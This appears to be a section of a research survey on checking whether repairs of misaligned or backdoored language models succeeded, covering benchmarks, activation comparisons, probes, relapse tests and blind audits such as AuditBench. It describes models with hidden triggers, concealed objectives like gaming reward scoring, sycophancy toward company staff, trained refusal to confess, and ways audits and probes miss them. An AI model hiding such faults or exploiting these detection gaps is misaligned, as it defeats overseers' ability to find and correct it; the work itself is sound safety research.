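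A repair can also improve test scores by making the model better at recognising tests. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any dataset that made the model more aware of being evaluated, made it refuse more harmless requests, or worsened any of the ten failures. The best dataset brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

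Researchers had already named and described each of these failures and built several benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues also chose models in which the failure was easy to measure, excluding any that already scored 90% or more on one of the benchmarks because they had too little room to improve. This procedure might have excluded a conditionally misaligned model, which could score that well on standard tests and still be dangerous.

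The company with the suspicious chat model has a harder problem, because it doesn't know which failure to test for. If it guessed deception, a method like this might well make the model more honest, and the separate benchmarks could confirm that. But neither the method nor the benchmarks would reveal that the model also gives poisonous recipes for fish. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach, because the agents can't optimise without a benchmark.

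### Making sure the model still works

An incoherent model can look safe. If a repair leaves a model answering every question with "B", a judge that checks for compliance with harmful requests should find none. A judge can also make the opposite error, as one did when it labelled a small Qwen model's single-letter answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge's harmfulness rates for the model generally rose with the perplexity of its answers, which is higher for less coherent text.

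They therefore recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. If training has left a model able to give only short answers, they also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of its task, such as multiple choice.

The choice of benchmark or judge can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has become safer. After training on school mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca for five passes, one judge rated fewer of its answers as harmful, while another rated more of them as complying with harmful requests. A repairer who picks the benchmark and judge after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion.

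Tests of a model's abilities have similar problems. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Yet the methods they reported lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods passed because the test had only 200 prompts, which left each score uncertain by about six points in either direction, and Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the uncertainty ranges before and after training didn't overlap. A loss of up to about 11 to 13 points could therefore pass. Using four times as many prompts would halve the largest loss that could pass.

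A stricter rule is to decide in advance how much loss is tolerable, say five points, and accept the repair only if the whole uncertainty range falls within that limit. Epifano used this rule to check that training on corrected answers did not produce worse medical advice than training on ordinary conversation. A small test makes a repair harder to approve under this rule, but easier under the one Chen and colleagues used.

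Some changes come from fine-tuning of any kind. Wang and colleagues found that measures such as hallucination worsened after both good and bad training, so they subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code. A repairer could similarly give a healthy sibling model the same repair training and measure what it loses.

### Comparing the repaired model with a reference

Behavioural tests alone cannot show that the cause of a fault is gone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deception. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model's internals can create false confidence.

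The simplest internal check is to measure how far the repaired model's weights are from those of a sound reference model, but this distance is a poor measure of success because useful training also moves the weights. In the three-weight example, the perfect repair (3, 1, 0) is 2 units from the aligned model (1, 1, 0). A model with weights (1.5, 1, 1) is only about 1.1 units away, but its trigger still has full strength.

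Distances between activations can mislead too. When Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, its internal representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether it was becoming more or less aligned. A check needs to cover what has changed inside the model as well as how much.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe one way to do this:

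1. Run 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it.
2. Average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. Convert these averages into the words they most resemble.
4. Add them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answers harmless questions, and see what it writes.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about doubling returns. The researchers gave such results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but was given no activations.

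The method also worked when the researchers compared fine-tuned models with the base model instead of the chat model they were fine-tuned from. The researchers tried this only on models trained to believe false facts, but the result is encouraging for anyone who can't find the aligned model that theirs was trained from.

If the comparison still turns up words from the harmful training after a repair, the repairer has good reason to doubt that the cause is gone. The absence of such words is harder to interpret. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false facts with an equal amount of unrelated text during training, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, although the models had still learned the facts to varying degrees. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed bad data with good, and produced models that misbehaved only when a cue was present. So the trace in the activations and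 the misbehaviour on ordinary questions might both disappear while the fault remains.

A repairer who already knows which internal feature drives the fault can measure it directly. Wang and colleagues did this and found that the toxic persona feature was still somewhat raised after retraining on health advice. A normal reading would be weaker evidence than a raised one, because several features contribute to emergent misalignment and the repairer may be measuring the wrong one.

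### Probes and proofs

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b for an activation h, where researchers choose the weights w and the number b to separate two kinds of examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes could detect sleeper agents like those that Hubinger and colleagues trained. They add that nobody yet knows whether the probes work on deceptive models that have had adversarial training.

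A probe that detects when a model is about to misbehave can help monitor the model in use, but it is less helpful for certifying a repair. If a model still has a working backdoor and the test prompts don't contain its trigger, the probe may give the same reading as it would for a repaired model.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores a much stricter standard, which is to prove mathematically how well a model performs. The obvious proof is to run the model on every input in a dataset and record the results. A shorter one would replace the activations with a small number of meaningful features and keep track of the error this introduces. If εₗ is the error after layer l, then

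εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where eₗ is the new error at that layer and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing one. If K were 2 at every layer, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. The study obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, but not for a whole model.

Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the model's performance on a given dataset, so it would not rule out a backdoor if the dataset contained no triggered prompts. However, the study reports early signs that features interact in unusual ways in sleeper agents, which may eventually help repairers look for backdoors without knowing the trigger.

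### Damaging the repaired model again

The repairer can also look for a remaining cause by training a copy of the repaired model and a copy of a healthy model on the same few harmful examples, and testing both every few steps to see how quickly they go bad. If the repaired model goes bad sooner, some of the old damage probably remains. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in models repaired with good advice.

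The two models should start from the same failure rate, and according to the theory that Huang and colleagues developed, small differences matter. If S is the chance, at some point in an answer, that the model will finish it well, a small training step changes that chance by an amount proportional to

S(1 − S).

This is 0.25 when S is 50%, about 0.01 when S is 99%, and about 0.001 when S is 99.9%. A small test couldn't distinguish a model that behaves well 99% of the time from one that does so 99.9% of the time. Yet for this reason the second might change ten times more slowly at first, even if both had the same hidden tendency to relapse. Comparing the whole course of the change is therefore safer than comparing only the first few steps.

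If a fault is slow to return, that doesn't prove the repair worked either. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly damaged and repaired a Llama model. In one experiment, the first repair lowered the unsafety score from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the score settled at about 77% and barely changed with either damaging or repairing training. Further damage had little effect because the model had become hard to change, though it was still very unsafe.

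The tester also has to guess what sort of harmful examples to use. Someone who doesn't know that the damage involved insecure code might use bad medical advice, and the repaired model could be no more vulnerable to that than a healthy one.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can measure how well the checking methods work. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit the scoring of its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger add that simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders could help recover the objective.

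AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They planted each one in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

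| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Conversations that Petri had already run | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6 |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| A helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0 |

Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, and lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate those false leads. The quality of the tools may explain these results, since Herbster and colleagues' later honesty direction worked much better on AuditBench models.

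The results depended heavily on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour by training a model on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. Audits were most successful on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, averaging 51.3% across tools. They were least successful on conversation-trained models with the stronger training, averaging 22.2%. On those models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

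One of the successful tools makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, which could be especially useful for finding a cue. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this. With the tool, the models produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because their training data had contained such users. The agent then tested how the models treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A company could use this tool on its suspicious chat model without knowing anything about the model's history.

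Very narrow faults are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts only when the acts would benefit one particular person. Audits based on the models' text never detected this fault unless the auditors already knew who that person was.

All of these audits involved faults that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool's success in such audits may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of what a model represents.

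A repairer can still use the success rates to estimate how much an unsuccessful search lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose a repaired model has a 50% chance of having such a fault, and the audit would find it 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 30%. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 44%.
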